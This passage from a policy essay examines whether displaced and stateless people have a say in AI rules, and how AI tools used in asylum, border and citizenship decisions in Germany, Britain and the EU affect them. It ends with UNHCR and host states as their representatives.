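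Some groups have a more explicit right to be heard. The Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views a right to express them in all matters affecting them, and the disability convention obliges states to consult disabled people through their organizations. The Independent Declaration, known for short as the *Jakarta Declaration on the Right to Participate* (2025), points out that a displaced or stateless child has an express right to be heard but loses it when she turns eighteen. This happens even though her views are supposed to carry more weight as she matures.

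A few lawyers and courts go further and treat participation as a legal right. Maisley (2017), in *The international right of rights?*, argues that civil society groups already have a right to take part in international law-making, because article 25 should apply internationally as well as at home. He concedes that most scholars disagree. Even if he is right, it is unclear whether the right would cover the AI Dialogue, which does not negotiate anything. R-SEAT, which campaigns for refugees to have seats in decision-making, reports in *A Global Case for Meaningful Refugee Participation* that a High Court ruling of November 2020 made refugee participation a constitutional right in Kenya. Such a ruling would bind only Kenyan authorities.

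### The Independent Declaration of 2025

In their 2020 article, Harley and Hobbs suggested that the UN adopt a non-binding declaration on refugees' right to be heard. Tristan Harley later helped lead a group that wrote one without the UN. The Kaldor Centre, a refugee law institute at UNSW Sydney, set up the group with the Asia Pacific Network of Refugees and Act for Peace, an Australian aid organization. The group launched the declaration in Geneva on 16 December 2025, alongside the Progress Review of the Global Refugee Forum, according to the Kaldor Centre's *An Independent Declaration on the Right to Participate*.

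The *Consultation Report* (2025) lists 18 drafters, a mix of displaced and stateless experts, academics, humanitarians and lawyers. Act for Peace's *Taking participation seriously*, written while the text was still a draft, gives the number as 20, including 12 refugee leaders. The group met online every month from January 2024 to June 2025 and once in person in Jakarta. It paid its members for their time. More than 100 individuals and organizations then commented on the draft, and one of the five public sessions was only for people who had been displaced or stateless.

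The drafters faced the same problem of scope as the theorists. Article 1 of the *Public Consultation Draft* (2025) gave displaced and stateless people a right to participate in "all decisions that directly or indirectly affect them", which is close to the purest form of the principle of all affected interests. Some commenters objected that it could give non-citizens participation rights that citizens lack, while others thought it did not go far enough. The final version covers decisions that affect people's "protection and human rights".

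The other articles set out what decision-makers must do. They should:

- involve people from the outset, before they have a finished proposal;
- take people's contributions into account and give reasons for the result;
- provide information in suitable languages and formats;
- pay for the support that people need to take part, and protect them from reprisals;
- offer a remedy when any of this fails.

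These duties would give displaced and stateless people standing but not a veto. The *Jakarta Declaration on the Right to Participate* requires only that a decision-maker be genuinely able to reach an outcome it did not favour at first. The commentary also rejects the idea that others can speak for displaced people, because even well-meaning proxies present matters according to their own priorities.

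The Declaration addresses private companies, among other decision-makers, in their relations with displaced and stateless people. Its examples concern matters such as aid, resettlement and legal status, so whether it covers the text of a model specification is open to interpretation. The commentary's test includes general decisions that affect the protection and human rights of displaced or stateless people differently from those of others. A rule on whether a chatbot helps with asylum claims would plausibly pass this test, and a rule on how it describes a persecuted minority might too, but a rule on the length of its answers would not.

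The Declaration uses the language of a treaty, with "shall" throughout and a right to a remedy, but no state negotiated or ratified it and no court can enforce it as law. Supporters sign up through a web form, *Endorse the Independent Declaration on the Right to Participate*, which is for organizations, institutions and governments, so the teacher would again need an organization. An AI company could endorse the Declaration in five minutes, and the practical effect would be that critics could hold the company to a public promise.

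Non-binding texts sometimes lead to binding law. Experts working at the UN's request wrote the Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement of 1998, and African states later based a binding treaty, the Kampala Convention of 2009, partly on them. Act for Peace hoped that the next step would be a formal conclusion by UNHCR's Executive Committee, a body of states whose conclusions carry some authority but are not binding either. But Milner, Alio and Gardi (2022), in *Meaningful Refugee Participation*, judged that refugee participation was still not a norm even in the institutions that deal with refugees. James Milner later helped draft the Declaration.

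### Four questions from Pitkin

Even a binding right to a say would not settle who speaks. Pittaluga and Sharifi, in *The Rule of Law and Meaningful Refugee Participation*, argue that legal recognition does little without mechanisms through which refugees can take part. Most such mechanisms involve a few people speaking for many. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is the standard analysis of what speaking for others requires.

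Pitkin began with two formal views, that a representative is someone people have authorized beforehand or someone who must answer to them afterwards. She found both incomplete, because a representative could satisfy either and still ignore everyone while in office. She also found resemblance insufficient. A refugee on a panel may share other refugees' experience without having any duty towards them. She defined representation as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". The second half distinguishes a representative from a guardian who only provides good care, because it treats the represented as people who have their own judgement and can object.

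Pitkin mostly had legislators in mind, who can vote on the decision themselves. People who speak for refugees and stateless people can usually only talk to those who decide, so their influence depends on what the listener has to do. Responsiveness also requires that people be able to get a message to their representative in the first place. Her account therefore suggests four questions to ask about any route into AI value-setting:

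1. **Who chose the speaker?** A speaker whom the company or the UN picked may be excellent, but has no authority from the people concerned.
2. **Who can replace the speaker?** If only the host institution can, the speaker has a reason to please it.
3. **What must the decision-maker do with what the speaker says?** The possible answers run from nothing, through giving reasons, to sharing the decision.
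4. **Who cannot reach the channel?** The people missing may have no phone or no papers, or may be afraid to be seen taking part.

The drafting of the Independent Declaration has a mixed record. Three organizations set up the group, and displaced people at large did not elect its members and could not replace them. The process did well on the third question for a voluntary exercise, since the drafters published the main criticisms and explained what they had changed. The consultation took place almost entirely online, which shut out people without an internet connection.

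Respondents to a survey such as OpenAI's speak only for themselves, so the first two questions apply to whoever designs the sample. The company currently does this, and nobody in the camps can give the job to someone else.

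## AI systems used at borders and in asylum and citizenship decisions

Governments already use AI on displaced and stateless people and rarely ask them how it should work. An asylum-seeker has little choice about the software an asylum office runs on her voice or interview, so she has a stronger claim to a say in how that software works than in how most companies' AI models work.

The systems also involve value judgements, although officials seldom call them that. Someone has to decide how much a doubtful result from a computer should count against an applicant, or whether it is worse to treat a child as an adult or the reverse.

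A hypothetical 17-year-old boy belongs to the Bidun, a stateless minority in Kuwait. He leaves without a passport, enters the European Union through Greece and applies for asylum in Germany. The table shows where someone like him could encounter AI. No single country necessarily uses all the tools listed, and he would encounter some of them only if he went on to the United Kingdom.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who sees it | How it can err |
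|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Past arrivals, border detections, news and internet searches | Expected number of arrivals | Planners | It misses a sudden crisis or people who leave few data |
| Border surveillance | Camera, radar or drone data | An alert that someone is moving | Border guards | It mistakes an animal for a person, or misses someone in danger |
| Biometric matching | Fingerprints and a photograph | A possible match with an earlier record | Registration and asylum staff | It links him to a stranger's record |
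| Origin | A speech sample or the spelling of his name | Likely dialects or countries | The official who interviews him | He speaks a mixed or border dialect |
| Age | A photograph of his face | An estimated age | Officials deciding whether to treat him as a child | An error of a year or two moves him past 18 |
| Case summary | The interview transcript | A short summary | The official who decides his claim | It omits or distorts a fact |
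| Risk scoring | Nationality, travel and immigration history | A score or category | Visa or enforcement staff | It repeats past discrimination |
| Monitoring and removal | Camp cameras, location data and case files | Alerts, or a list of cases to pursue | Guards and enforcement staff | It relies on a nationality he does not have |

### Forecasts, surveillance and biometric matching

*Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale* (Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin, 2022) describes a model that predicts asylum applications in Europe up to four weeks ahead, using official statistics and data on news events and internet searches. Such forecasts deal with groups, so an asylum seeker will probably never know that they were counted in one. A government could use a forecast to prepare beds or to send more guards, and the forecast's accuracy does not affect which it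 chooses.

At the border, software can detect people in camera and radar data and alert a guard. The alert shows where a person is, but not whether they intend to ask for asylum. Even a correct detection can therefore harm someone if guards respond by forcing them back across the border.

Biometric matching is the first stage at which the state links the software's output to the boy's file. Germany's national asylum office, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF), compares every new photograph with those already in its case system, with no lower age limit. Members of parliament asked how often this produced wrong matches. The federal government's written answer of November 2023, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, said that the office did not keep figures. The government also could not say how often the matching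 had prevented a duplicate application, so outsiders cannot measure its benefits or its errors.

Germany also checks people against Eurodac, the EU's asylum database. A new version started on 12 June 2026, according to BAMF's *Häufig gestellte Fragen zu Eurodac III* (2026). It holds facial images as well as fingerprints and covers children from the age of six. If a false match links the boy to an application in another name, he may have to explain someone else's history.

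### Estimating where someone comes from

BAMF's internal instructions, the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, allow staff to ask applicants without a valid passport, such as the boy, to give a speech sample by telephone. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research traces the introduction of this system in 2017 to the large number of arrivals in 2015 and 2016, and to the scandal of Franco A., a German far-right extremist who obtained protection by pretending to be Syrian.

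Juliane Beck explains the procedure in Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026). The applicant describes a picture in his mother tongue for two or three minutes. The software compares his pronunciation and sentence structure with statistical models of Dari, Farsi and five Arabic dialects. It returns probabilities, such as 85 per cent Gulf Arabic, 10 per cent Levantine and 5 per cent Maghrebi. The report goes into his file, and the interviewer can use it to prepare questions.

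BAMF used its dialect recognition software 29,632 times in 2022 and 22,947 times in the first half of 2023. According to the German government, the software's report supported the applicant's account in 78 per cent of cases in 2022 and 81 per cent in early 2023. Staff recorded these results by hand, and the government warned that their reliability was limited. In the office's own tests, the share of Arabic dialects that the software recognized correctly rose from about 80 per cent in 2017 to about 87 per cent in 2023. The government said no error rate existed because the result was only one clue among several.

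If the software has the same 13 per cent error rate in real cases as in the test, most of its unsupportive reports could concern people telling the truth. Suppose that 92 of every 100 applicants are truthful about where they come from. The software would wrongly contradict 12 truthful applicants and correctly contradict seven of the other eight, giving 19 unsupportive reports, the same share as in early 2023. This calculation is simplified, since a wrongly identified dialect may still fit the applicant's country, and the test covered only Arabic. But an official who treats an unsupportive report as strong evidence of lying is probably making a mistake.

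Beck points out that the tool is least suited to people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and people whose speech has changed during years of moving. The Bidun boy could easily be one of them. Kuwait has long claimed that many Bidun are really Iraqis or other foreigners who are hiding their papers. If the software classifies his speech as Iraqi Arabic, its report will appear to confirm the claim that made him stateless. Even a correct result would show only where he learned to speak, not whether he is a citizen, since neighbours with the same dialect may be citizens or stateless.

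There is little independent evidence on BAMF's dialect recognition software. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated it in 2024, but the results were still unpublished when Beck wrote in June 2026. BAMF added Pashto in July 2022 and dropped it in April 2023. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* quotes Mark Liberman, who directs the University of Pennsylvania consortium that supplies most of the training data. He said that drawing clear lines between spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto was "probably pretty much hopeless", though he added that he was no expert on those languages. Even so, seven other European countries had joined a pilot project.

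BAMF also has software that estimates an Arabic speaker's country of origin from his name, using about a billion names. BAMF ran the software 27,385 times in 2022. The result supported the applicant in 26 per cent of cases and did not support him in 25 per cent. In the remaining 49 per cent, it gave no indication or one that staff could not verify. The government declined to explain how the software works because the developer owns the intellectual property.

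### Estimating age

If the boy reached the United Kingdom instead, officials might question whether he was a child. In July 2025, the government announced that it would trial facial age estimation, which estimates a person's age from a photograph. Ministers thought it would probably be the most cost-effective option they had considered.

In *We Need to Start Talking About Artificial Intelligence and Statelessness*, Jason Tucker (2025) objected that the British government would be using a product made to check the age of shoppers. He argued that such software more often overestimates the age of people with darker skin, and that a stateless child classed as an adult could lose safeguards such as a lower citizenship application fee. His article gives no test results for the British system. The best public figures on the technology come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,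 which tested software from six developers in 2024. On visa photographs, the lowest average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women and girls.

An age estimate that is off by three years on average can be good enough for selling alcohol, because a shop can ask everyone who looks under 25 for identification. The choice is harder for an asylum office. If it treats people as adults whenever the estimate is 18 or more, it will place many 17-year-olds in adult accommodation. If it sets the line at 25, it will place fewer children with adults but house more adults with children. Better software reduces both errors, but how many of one to accept to avoid the other is still a question about values, and people who went through the system as children have experience relevant to answering it.

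### Summaries and policy searches in Britain

The UK Home Office has two AI tools for officials who decide asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search uses the department's own policy notes to answer officials' questions about conditions in a country. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by the campaigning organization Open Rights Group with SOAS University of London, reports that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the briefing, the search tool came into full use in July 2025 and the summarisation tool followed in April 2026.

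The main evidence for the tools is the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which covers pilots between May and December 2024. In each pilot, the department compared officials who had the tool with those who did not.

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
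| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32 per cent of the time spent on transcripts) | 37 minutes |
| Replies to the survey used | 26 | 39 |
| Would go on using it | 65 per cent | 54 per cent |

Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tools. But the department chose the offices because they were available, and officials reported their own times. The pilots were too small to show whether the tools affected some groups differently.

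Another weakness is that the pilot measured decision quality only with summaries that had already passed an expert check. Technical specialists compared each summary with the interview before any official saw it, and removed the 9 per cent they found inaccurate or incomplete. According to Alsherif and Deen, officials do not have to compare the summaries with the transcript now that the tool is in general use. If the error rate has stayed the same and nobody removes the bad summaries, about one in 11 of the summaries officials receive would be inaccurate or incomplete.

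Of the 26 officials who replied to the survey, only 42 per cent thought the summary gave the right amount of information, and 23 per cent, about six people, were not fully confident in it. Neither the campaigners nor the department can draw strong conclusions from so few replies. The summaries also lacked references to the transcript, which made suspicious sentences harder to check.

The Bidun boy speaks Arabic, so an interpreter would put his answers into English, an official would record them, and the model would summarise the record. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that the risk of inaccuracy and misinterpretation is higher in interviews with people whose first language is not English. If the interpreter says "Kuwaiti" where the boy said "from Kuwait", the summary may describe him as a national of Kuwait when he is stateless. He would have difficulty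 correcting the error because the Home Office does not tell applicants that it uses AI in their cases, and they cannot see the summaries.

### Risk scores, monitoring and removal

People can be given risk scores before they travel and again after their claims fail. From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" that sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green groups, partly by nationality. Applicants in the red group faced closer scrutiny and were more likely to be refused. Refusals could also count in later assessments of the same nationality, and so make further refusals more likely. The department withdrew the tool in August 2020 after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaigning charity, challenged it in court.

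For people already in the UK, the Home Office has used a tool to recommend which immigration cases its staff should pursue, including for removal. Documents obtained in 2024 by the campaign group Privacy International showed that staff had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. Staff still made the decisions, but accepting a recommendation took less work than rejecting it.

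An incorrect nationality in a database is particularly dangerous for stateless people at this stage. Removal requires a country that will admit them, and the error can lead officials to believe that one exists. The boy could spend months in detention while officials ask Iraq for travel documents that Iraq has no reason to issue.

Greece has tried automated monitoring in reception centres for asylum-seekers. One system analysed camera footage for unusual movements, and another controlled entry with biometrics. In April 2024 the Greek data protection authority fined the migration ministry €175,000, partly because its risk assessments for the systems were seriously incomplete. The regulator defended residents' interests, but it acted after the ministry had bought the systems.

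### Backlogs, consistency and cost

German asylum cases took an average of 12.2 months in 2025, the longest on record, and 43.5 per cent exceeded the EU's six-month limit, according to osna.fm's *Germany's BAMF Asylum Delays Spike to 12.2 Months*. Such delays are a problem for governments, and they also harm applicants, who cannot plan their lives and often cannot bring their families to join them.

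The German cabinet approved a bill on AI in migration administration on 29 July 2026, the date in Deutschlandfunk's *Kabinettsbeschluss* (2026), and the Bundestag is now considering it. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) justifies the bill by steadily rising numbers of applications, inconsistent practice, and a lack of money and staff. It would let authorities do three things:

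- train AI systems on applicants' files, including sensitive data such as religion where safeguards are in place;
- analyse completed cases for patterns in how officials decide them;
- compare an applicant's statements with public information on the internet when there are specific reasons to doubt them.

The article *Gesetzesvorhaben im Bundestag* in the newspaper taz says the internet checks would match photographs, but the bill as the government sent it to parliament excludes biometric data from them. Officials would have to assess every result themselves, and the bill leaves all final decisions to people.

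The claim about rising numbers is doubtful for asylum, although the bill also covers visas and residence permits. *KI im Asylwesen*, a report from the aggregator Head Topics, notes that asylum applications have fallen since 2024 while processing times remain long, which suggests that volume is only part of the problem. The British pilots don't show that AI shortens the wait either. They measured the minutes officials spent reading and researching, not the months between application and decision. Saving officials' time shortens the wait only if applicants are waiting for those officials. The Home Office said it would need a larger sample and the costs of full deployment to judge value for money.

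Germany's BAMF had spent about two million euros on dialect recognition by July 2018, and *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) concluded that the agency's digital tools had brought few results for the money. The new bill projects no additional administrative costs, because it permits authorities to use AI but does not require them to. Local authorities called this unrealistic, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Bundeskabinett*, since they would have to pay for training and equipment.

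Consistency is the most attractive of the three aims, because the outcome for applicants with similar stories should not depend on which official they get. But a system trained on past decisions also learns past mistakes. *When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025) applied three machine-learning methods to more than 59,000 Canadian refugee decisions. The methods gave different and sometimes contradictory signals about fairness, and the predictive models often relied on procedural details instead of legally relevant facts. The study did not test how a current language model would decide a claim, but it gives a reason to doubt that a German system could find the right pattern from old files alone.

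The bill is meant to keep names and dates of birth in some training data because a name can indicate region, social background or religion. This could help an official notice that an applicant belongs to a persecuted minority. It could equally lead the system to treat an applicant as less credible because officials have often disbelieved people with that name. The bill forbids discriminatory algorithms and requires an evaluation at least every five years, which is a long interval for an AI system and far longer than most asylum cases take.

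### Tucker on citizenship bias

Stateless people are exposed to all these errors and to one of their own. Tucker, in *Statelessness Studies in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that many data systems assume everyone is a citizen of somewhere. He adapts the idea from Caroline Criado-Pérez, who showed how medicine had treated the male body as the standard for everyone. His argument goes roughly as follows:

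1. A designer copies a list of nationalities that lacks a "stateless" option, so someone without a nationality has to choose a wrong answer or leave the question blank.
2. Other organizations buy, adapt or connect to the system. The omission spreads into areas such as travel and employment, where it may be hard to trace.
3. Because states have excluded many stateless people from services, there are few good data about them. An AI system trained on records of past users may treat them as ineligible or fail to recognize them at all.
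4. Old data remain in use after people acquire citizenship, so a system can go on excluding a community whose legal problem has been solved.

He adds that mistakes in systems for passports or citizenship could put someone's nationality in doubt, and so create new cases of statelessness.

The first step is convincing, and the problem it describes is the easiest to fix. The international standard for passports already has a code for stateless people, so a designer can simply add that option to a menu. But the option is useful only if someone has the authority to select it. Many countries have no procedure for recognizing statelessness, and an official in a hurry may enter the boy as Kuwaiti because he was born in Kuwait.

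The later steps are plausible but mostly untested. Tucker's main example is the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud and wrongly demanded money from thousands of families. It shows how a biased system can ruin lives, but the victims were mainly people on low incomes and from ethnic minorities, and Tucker does not present it as a case about statelessness. He also gives no error rate for stateless people in any system. An audit would require data on who is stateless, and one of his complaints is that such data is scarce.

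Better data do not always solve the problem. Caribou's *Statelessness and Digital Identity* (2025) argues that entering a new identity register does not resolve a disputed nationality and may make a person's position worse. A register that lists the boy as a foreigner gives him an official record but also makes the state's classification of him harder to overturn.

Tucker suggests that carefully designed AI systems could help authorities identify stateless people or warn them when people may lose their nationality. He acknowledges that the same ability to find patterns could also help a government pick out an unwanted group and take away its citizenship. He wants UNHCR to lead on standards and to raise statelessness in the AI Dialogue and with the Scientific Panel.

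### What the EU AI Act gives people

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed rules on these systems. It does not apply to the Home Office's tools in Britain, but it does cover Germany. Annex III lists four types of migration system as high-risk when public authorities use them:

- lie detectors and similar tools;
- systems that assess whether a person poses a security, health or irregular-migration risk;
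- systems that help examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of evidence;
- systems that detect, recognize or identify people, except for checks of travel documents.

The list does not include forecasts of total arrivals. It also leaves out applications for citizenship and for recognition as a stateless person, although statelessness applications may be covered where they lead to a residence permit. Leaving out these applications is a serious gap for people whose main problem is their nationality.

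A listed system can also fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence a decision. Governments already describe their tools in almost these words. If a dialect report is only one clue for an interviewer, BAMF could argue that it is preparatory. But the exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, and estimating a person's origin from their voice looks much like profiling, so the argument might well fail.

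For systems that remain high-risk, the Act requires human oversight, checks on data quality and, for public bodies, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. An authority must tell people when it uses such a system to make or assist a decision about them. People seriously affected by the decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role, and anyone can complain to the supervisory authority.

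The public will learn less about these systems than about most others. Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but entries for migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. A refugee-led organization could not use the database to find out which tools an asylum office has.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Older systems may have longer, since the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply, and until the end of 2030 for AI in large EU databases such as Eurodac. If the boy applies this autumn, his case may well be over before he can rely on the Act's right to an explanation. General data protection law already restricts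 decisions made solely by machines, but it helps less when an official signs each decision.

Tucker hopes that the Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities might protect stateless people. The ban could cover statelessness as a "social or economic situation", but it concerns systems that manipulate someone's behaviour and cause significant harm, so it would not normally apply to a database that records the wrong nationality. He also urges researchers to inform the EU's AI Office about statelessness. For asylum tools, it would make sense to approach national data protection authorities as well, because the Act makes them or similar bodies responsible for most of the supervision.

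The Act contains no duty to consult the people whom a migration system assesses. According to one of its recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, authorities carrying out a rights assessment could involve representatives of affected groups. In its bill, the German government states that it did not need to involve interest groups because the rules have no effect outside the administration. Several organizations commented anyway, including Pro Asyl, Caritas and AlgorithmWatch, and Head Topics reports that 37 organizations signed a joint statement asking for clear limits and independent control.

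### Contesting a decision and changing the rules

The right to contest a decision lets someone argue that the system got his own case wrong, while a say over the rules would let him object to how it treats everyone in his position. In Germany, the Bidun boy has some right to contest the decision. He can dispute the dialect report at his interview, offer other evidence, and appeal if BAMF rejects his claim. But Beck, in Verfassungsblog, notes that he cannot examine how the software reached its result or how much weight the official gave it. She found no pending court cases on the tool.

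Challenges by individuals can change a rule. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that BAMF had acted unlawfully when it read the data on an asylum-seeker's phone. BAMF then changed its procedure to require a qualified lawyer to decide whether demanding the access codes is necessary and proportionate. In Britain, a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group argues that the Home Office's tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports that the opinion could help applicants challenge decisions, although they must first find out that the Home Office used the tools.

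Courts review past practice and usually decide only whether it was lawful. A lawful system can still have a bad threshold or an inadequate list of nationalities. An office that loses a case then designs the replacement system itself. Most applicants also have good reason to leave such cases to someone else, because they want protection quickly and may drop a challenge once they get it.

Alsherif and Deen want the UK government to suspend both tools and consult civil society before it deploys any AI in the asylum system again, with the findings published and independently reviewed. The consultation would come before the decision, which is a clear improvement on a lawsuit. But it might not include refugees, since a ministry could meet the requirement by consulting a few established charities. The Independent Declaration would close that gap, since it asks decision-makers to involve displaced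 and stateless people themselves.

Former child refugees could advise on where to set the age threshold, and stateless people could check the nationality menu without learning how to deceive an official. A government might object that applicants should not design the tests they have to pass. That is a fair reason to keep some details of fraud detection confidential and to prevent anyone from influencing their own case, but it does not apply to most of the choices described here.

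## UNHCR and host states as representatives of displaced people

A ministry or AI company that wants to know what displaced people need can most easily ask UNHCR. If nobody asks, diplomats may assume that host governments will raise the subject. UNHCR and host states are both trustees, which means they act for displaced people on their own judgement of those people's interests. Displaced people did not choose them. Even conscientious trustees can misjudge those interests, and both UNHCR and host states also have interests of their own.

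### Who controls UNHCR

UNHCR gets its authority from states. The UN General Assembly's *Statute of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees* (1950) gives the High Commissioner the tasks of protecting refugees internationally and helping governments find permanent solutions for them. The Assembly elects the High Commissioner on the Secretary-General's nomination, and both the Assembly and the UN's Economic and Social Council can give the office policy directives. Refugees have no part in these decisions. The present High Commissioner, Barham Salih, whom states elected, is a former president of Iraq and was once a refugee himself, so he has the resemblance to refugees that Pitkin thought insufficient for representation.

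The Statute also requires UNHCR's work to be "of an entirely non-political character", which could restrict what it says about AI. Advising a company on how its chatbot should explain asylum procedures is plainly humanitarian, but it is harder to keep politics out of advice on how the chatbot should describe the Rohingya, whose name Myanmar's government rejects.

UNHCR's mandate is stronger for some groups than for others. Its Statute covers refugees, except those whom another UN agency already helps, which leaves out most Palestine refugees in the Middle East. In 1974 the General Assembly gave UNHCR a limited role under the 1961 treaty on reducing statelessness, and in the 1990s it extended this role to stateless people in general. UNHCR has no comparable general mandate for internally displaced people. *A surrogate state* (Slaughter and Crisp 2009) describes how UNHCR agreed to lead the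 UN's work on their protection, camps and emergency shelter after a reform that began in 2005. This role comes from a division of labour among aid agencies, so it gives UNHCR a fairly weak claim to speak for internally displaced people, who are the largest group of displaced people.

More than 100 states, including the main donors and many host states, sit on UNHCR's Executive Committee, which approves the agency's budget and advises the High Commissioner. Bangladesh is a member even though it has never joined the Refugee Convention. UNHCR's Statute also gives host governments some control over the agency's staff by letting them approve the representative it appoints in their country.

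Funding gives donors more influence over UNHCR. The UN's regular budget pays only for UNHCR's administration, and voluntary contributions, mostly from governments, pay for everything else. In 2024 the United States provided around 40 per cent of UNHCR's funding, and in 2025 the total fell by about a quarter. UNHCR may hesitate to criticize a donor's border technology even if the donor has made no threat. An office that is cutting cash assistance will also find it hard to justify spending on a consultation about chatbots.

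### Host states and diplomatic protection

A host state speaks for refugees because they are on its territory. It has jurisdiction over everyone there and decides whether refugees may work or leave a camp, so it knows a good deal about them. But jurisdiction is power over people, and it does not require their agreement.

Under the international law of diplomatic protection, a state can formally take up the case of a person whom another state has wronged, through negotiation or in an international court. Traditionally, only the person's state of nationality could do this, so diplomatic protection did not help stateless people and helped refugees very little.

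In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, proposed an exception. Under article 8 of its *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection*, a state may protect a stateless person who lives there lawfully and habitually, or a refugee who lives there on the same terms and whom it has recognized. The exception is narrow in several ways:

- The state may act but does not have to, however strong the case.
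- The person must have been living there lawfully both when the injury happened and when the state presents the claim.
- The host state cannot use the article against a refugee's own state of nationality, which is often the state that did the most harm.
- The articles are not a treaty. *Articles on Diplomatic Protection*, a Cambridge University Press reference text, gives their status as "no convention envisaged". In 2006 an English court, hearing a case about British residents held at Guantánamo Bay, found that article 8 was not yet part of international law.

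Suppose a Congolese refugee who lives lawfully in Kenya changes planes in a third country, where police detain her for weeks because of a false face match. If the detention broke international law and the local courts gave her no remedy, Kenya could complain to that country's government on her behalf, through a procedure called diplomatic protection. Kenya could not use this procedure against OpenAI over its Model Spec, because OpenAI is not a state. Diplomatic protection deals with injuries that governments have caused, so it is of little use for deciding in advance what an AI system should value.

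The article bars claims against a refugee's state of nationality, but its rule for stateless people has no such bar, so Bangladesh could in principle bring a claim against Myanmar for the Rohingya teacher in Cox's Bazar. To do so, it would have to treat her as stateless and lawfully resident, but her registration card describes her as a "Forcibly Displaced Myanmar National", and Bangladesh's policy is that she belongs in Myanmar and should go back.

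States that do not host displaced people can also represent their interests. In 2019 The Gambia, in West Africa, brought a case against Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over its treatment of the Rohingya. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had not suffered any injury, and the International Court of Justice rejected the objection in 2022. Similarly, any government could raise displaced people's interests in the 2027 consultations on AI. A government that hosts few refugees may find this easier because it has less to lose, though refugees would have no more control over what it said than over what a host state said.

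### What trustees can offer

Trustees can attend meetings that are closed to displaced people. The Statute entitles the High Commissioner to present views to the General Assembly, the Economic and Social Council and their subsidiary bodies, and the Assembly considers UNHCR's annual report as a separate agenda item. Refugee-led organizations have no comparable access. Host states have even better access than UNHCR because they take part in the 2027 consultations as full parties.

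UNHCR also knows things that no single refugee could, because it compares laws and practice across more than 200 countries and sees the same failure occur in several of them. An asylum-seeker can explain how a wrong dialect report affected her case, and UNHCR may be able to tell the government that another asylum office has made the same mistake.

UNHCR's legal mandate also matters. Kagan (2011), in *We live in a country of UNHCR*, quotes Volker Türk, then the agency's head of international protection, who called the agency's protection work unique in international law because an international institution intercedes directly for individuals. A government may dislike hearing from UNHCR about a detained asylum-seeker, but it cannot easily deny that UNHCR has the right to raise the case.

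The strongest argument for letting trustees such as UNHCR speak for displaced people is that some cannot represent themselves. A child alone in a detention centre is in no position to found an association, and a stateless family in hiding may be safer if nobody knows where they are. If only elected representatives could speak for refugees, such people would have no one to speak for them. The argument is much weaker for refugees who have organized and are asking to be heard, because a trustee may be taking their place.

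### UNHCR as a surrogate state

The more UNHCR does for refugees, the more it resembles a government, but one that they cannot vote out. Slaughter, who worked for a refugee aid organization, and Crisp, who then headed UNHCR's own policy and evaluation service, traced how this happened:

1. UNHCR began with refugees in post-war Europe, where host states had resources and countries such as Australia and the United States resettled many people.
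2. From the 1960s, large refugee movements took place in Africa and other poorer regions. Host governments had less money, and few refugees could expect resettlement.
3. In the 1980s and 1990s, rich countries made it harder for asylum-seekers to reach them. Host governments in poorer regions responded by confining refugees to camps and saying that they would admit them only if others met their needs.
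4. UNHCR filled the gap. It registered people, ran camps and provided schools, clinics and even some policing, often for decades.

Slaughter and Crisp concluded that UNHCR had come to look like a "surrogate state", with its own territory (the camps), citizens (the refugees) and public services. In a Tanzanian camp, Burundian women told an anthropologist that UNHCR was "a better husband" because it provided what their husbands used to provide. Slaughter and Crisp rejected the charge that UNHCR had built this system to increase its own power, but conceded that the UN's culture can favour cautious approaches that states will accept.

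Kagan, then policy director of the legal aid organization Asylum Access, agreed that states were mainly responsible. Writing about the Middle East, he argued that host governments gain politically when the UN visibly looks after refugees, because the UN's role explains why refugees can stay for decades without becoming part of the country. He thought pressing such governments to take over was often unrealistic, and that it would be better to admit that UNHCR does the work, set out its duties in a clear agreement, and require it to follow due process.

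His division of labour is sensible for services. The UN can run a clinic or decide who is a refugee, but only the state can refrain from deporting or detaining refugees. However, he doesn't assign the task of speaking for refugees politically to either one. A surrogate state of this kind gives refugees healthcare and identity cards but no equivalent of an election.

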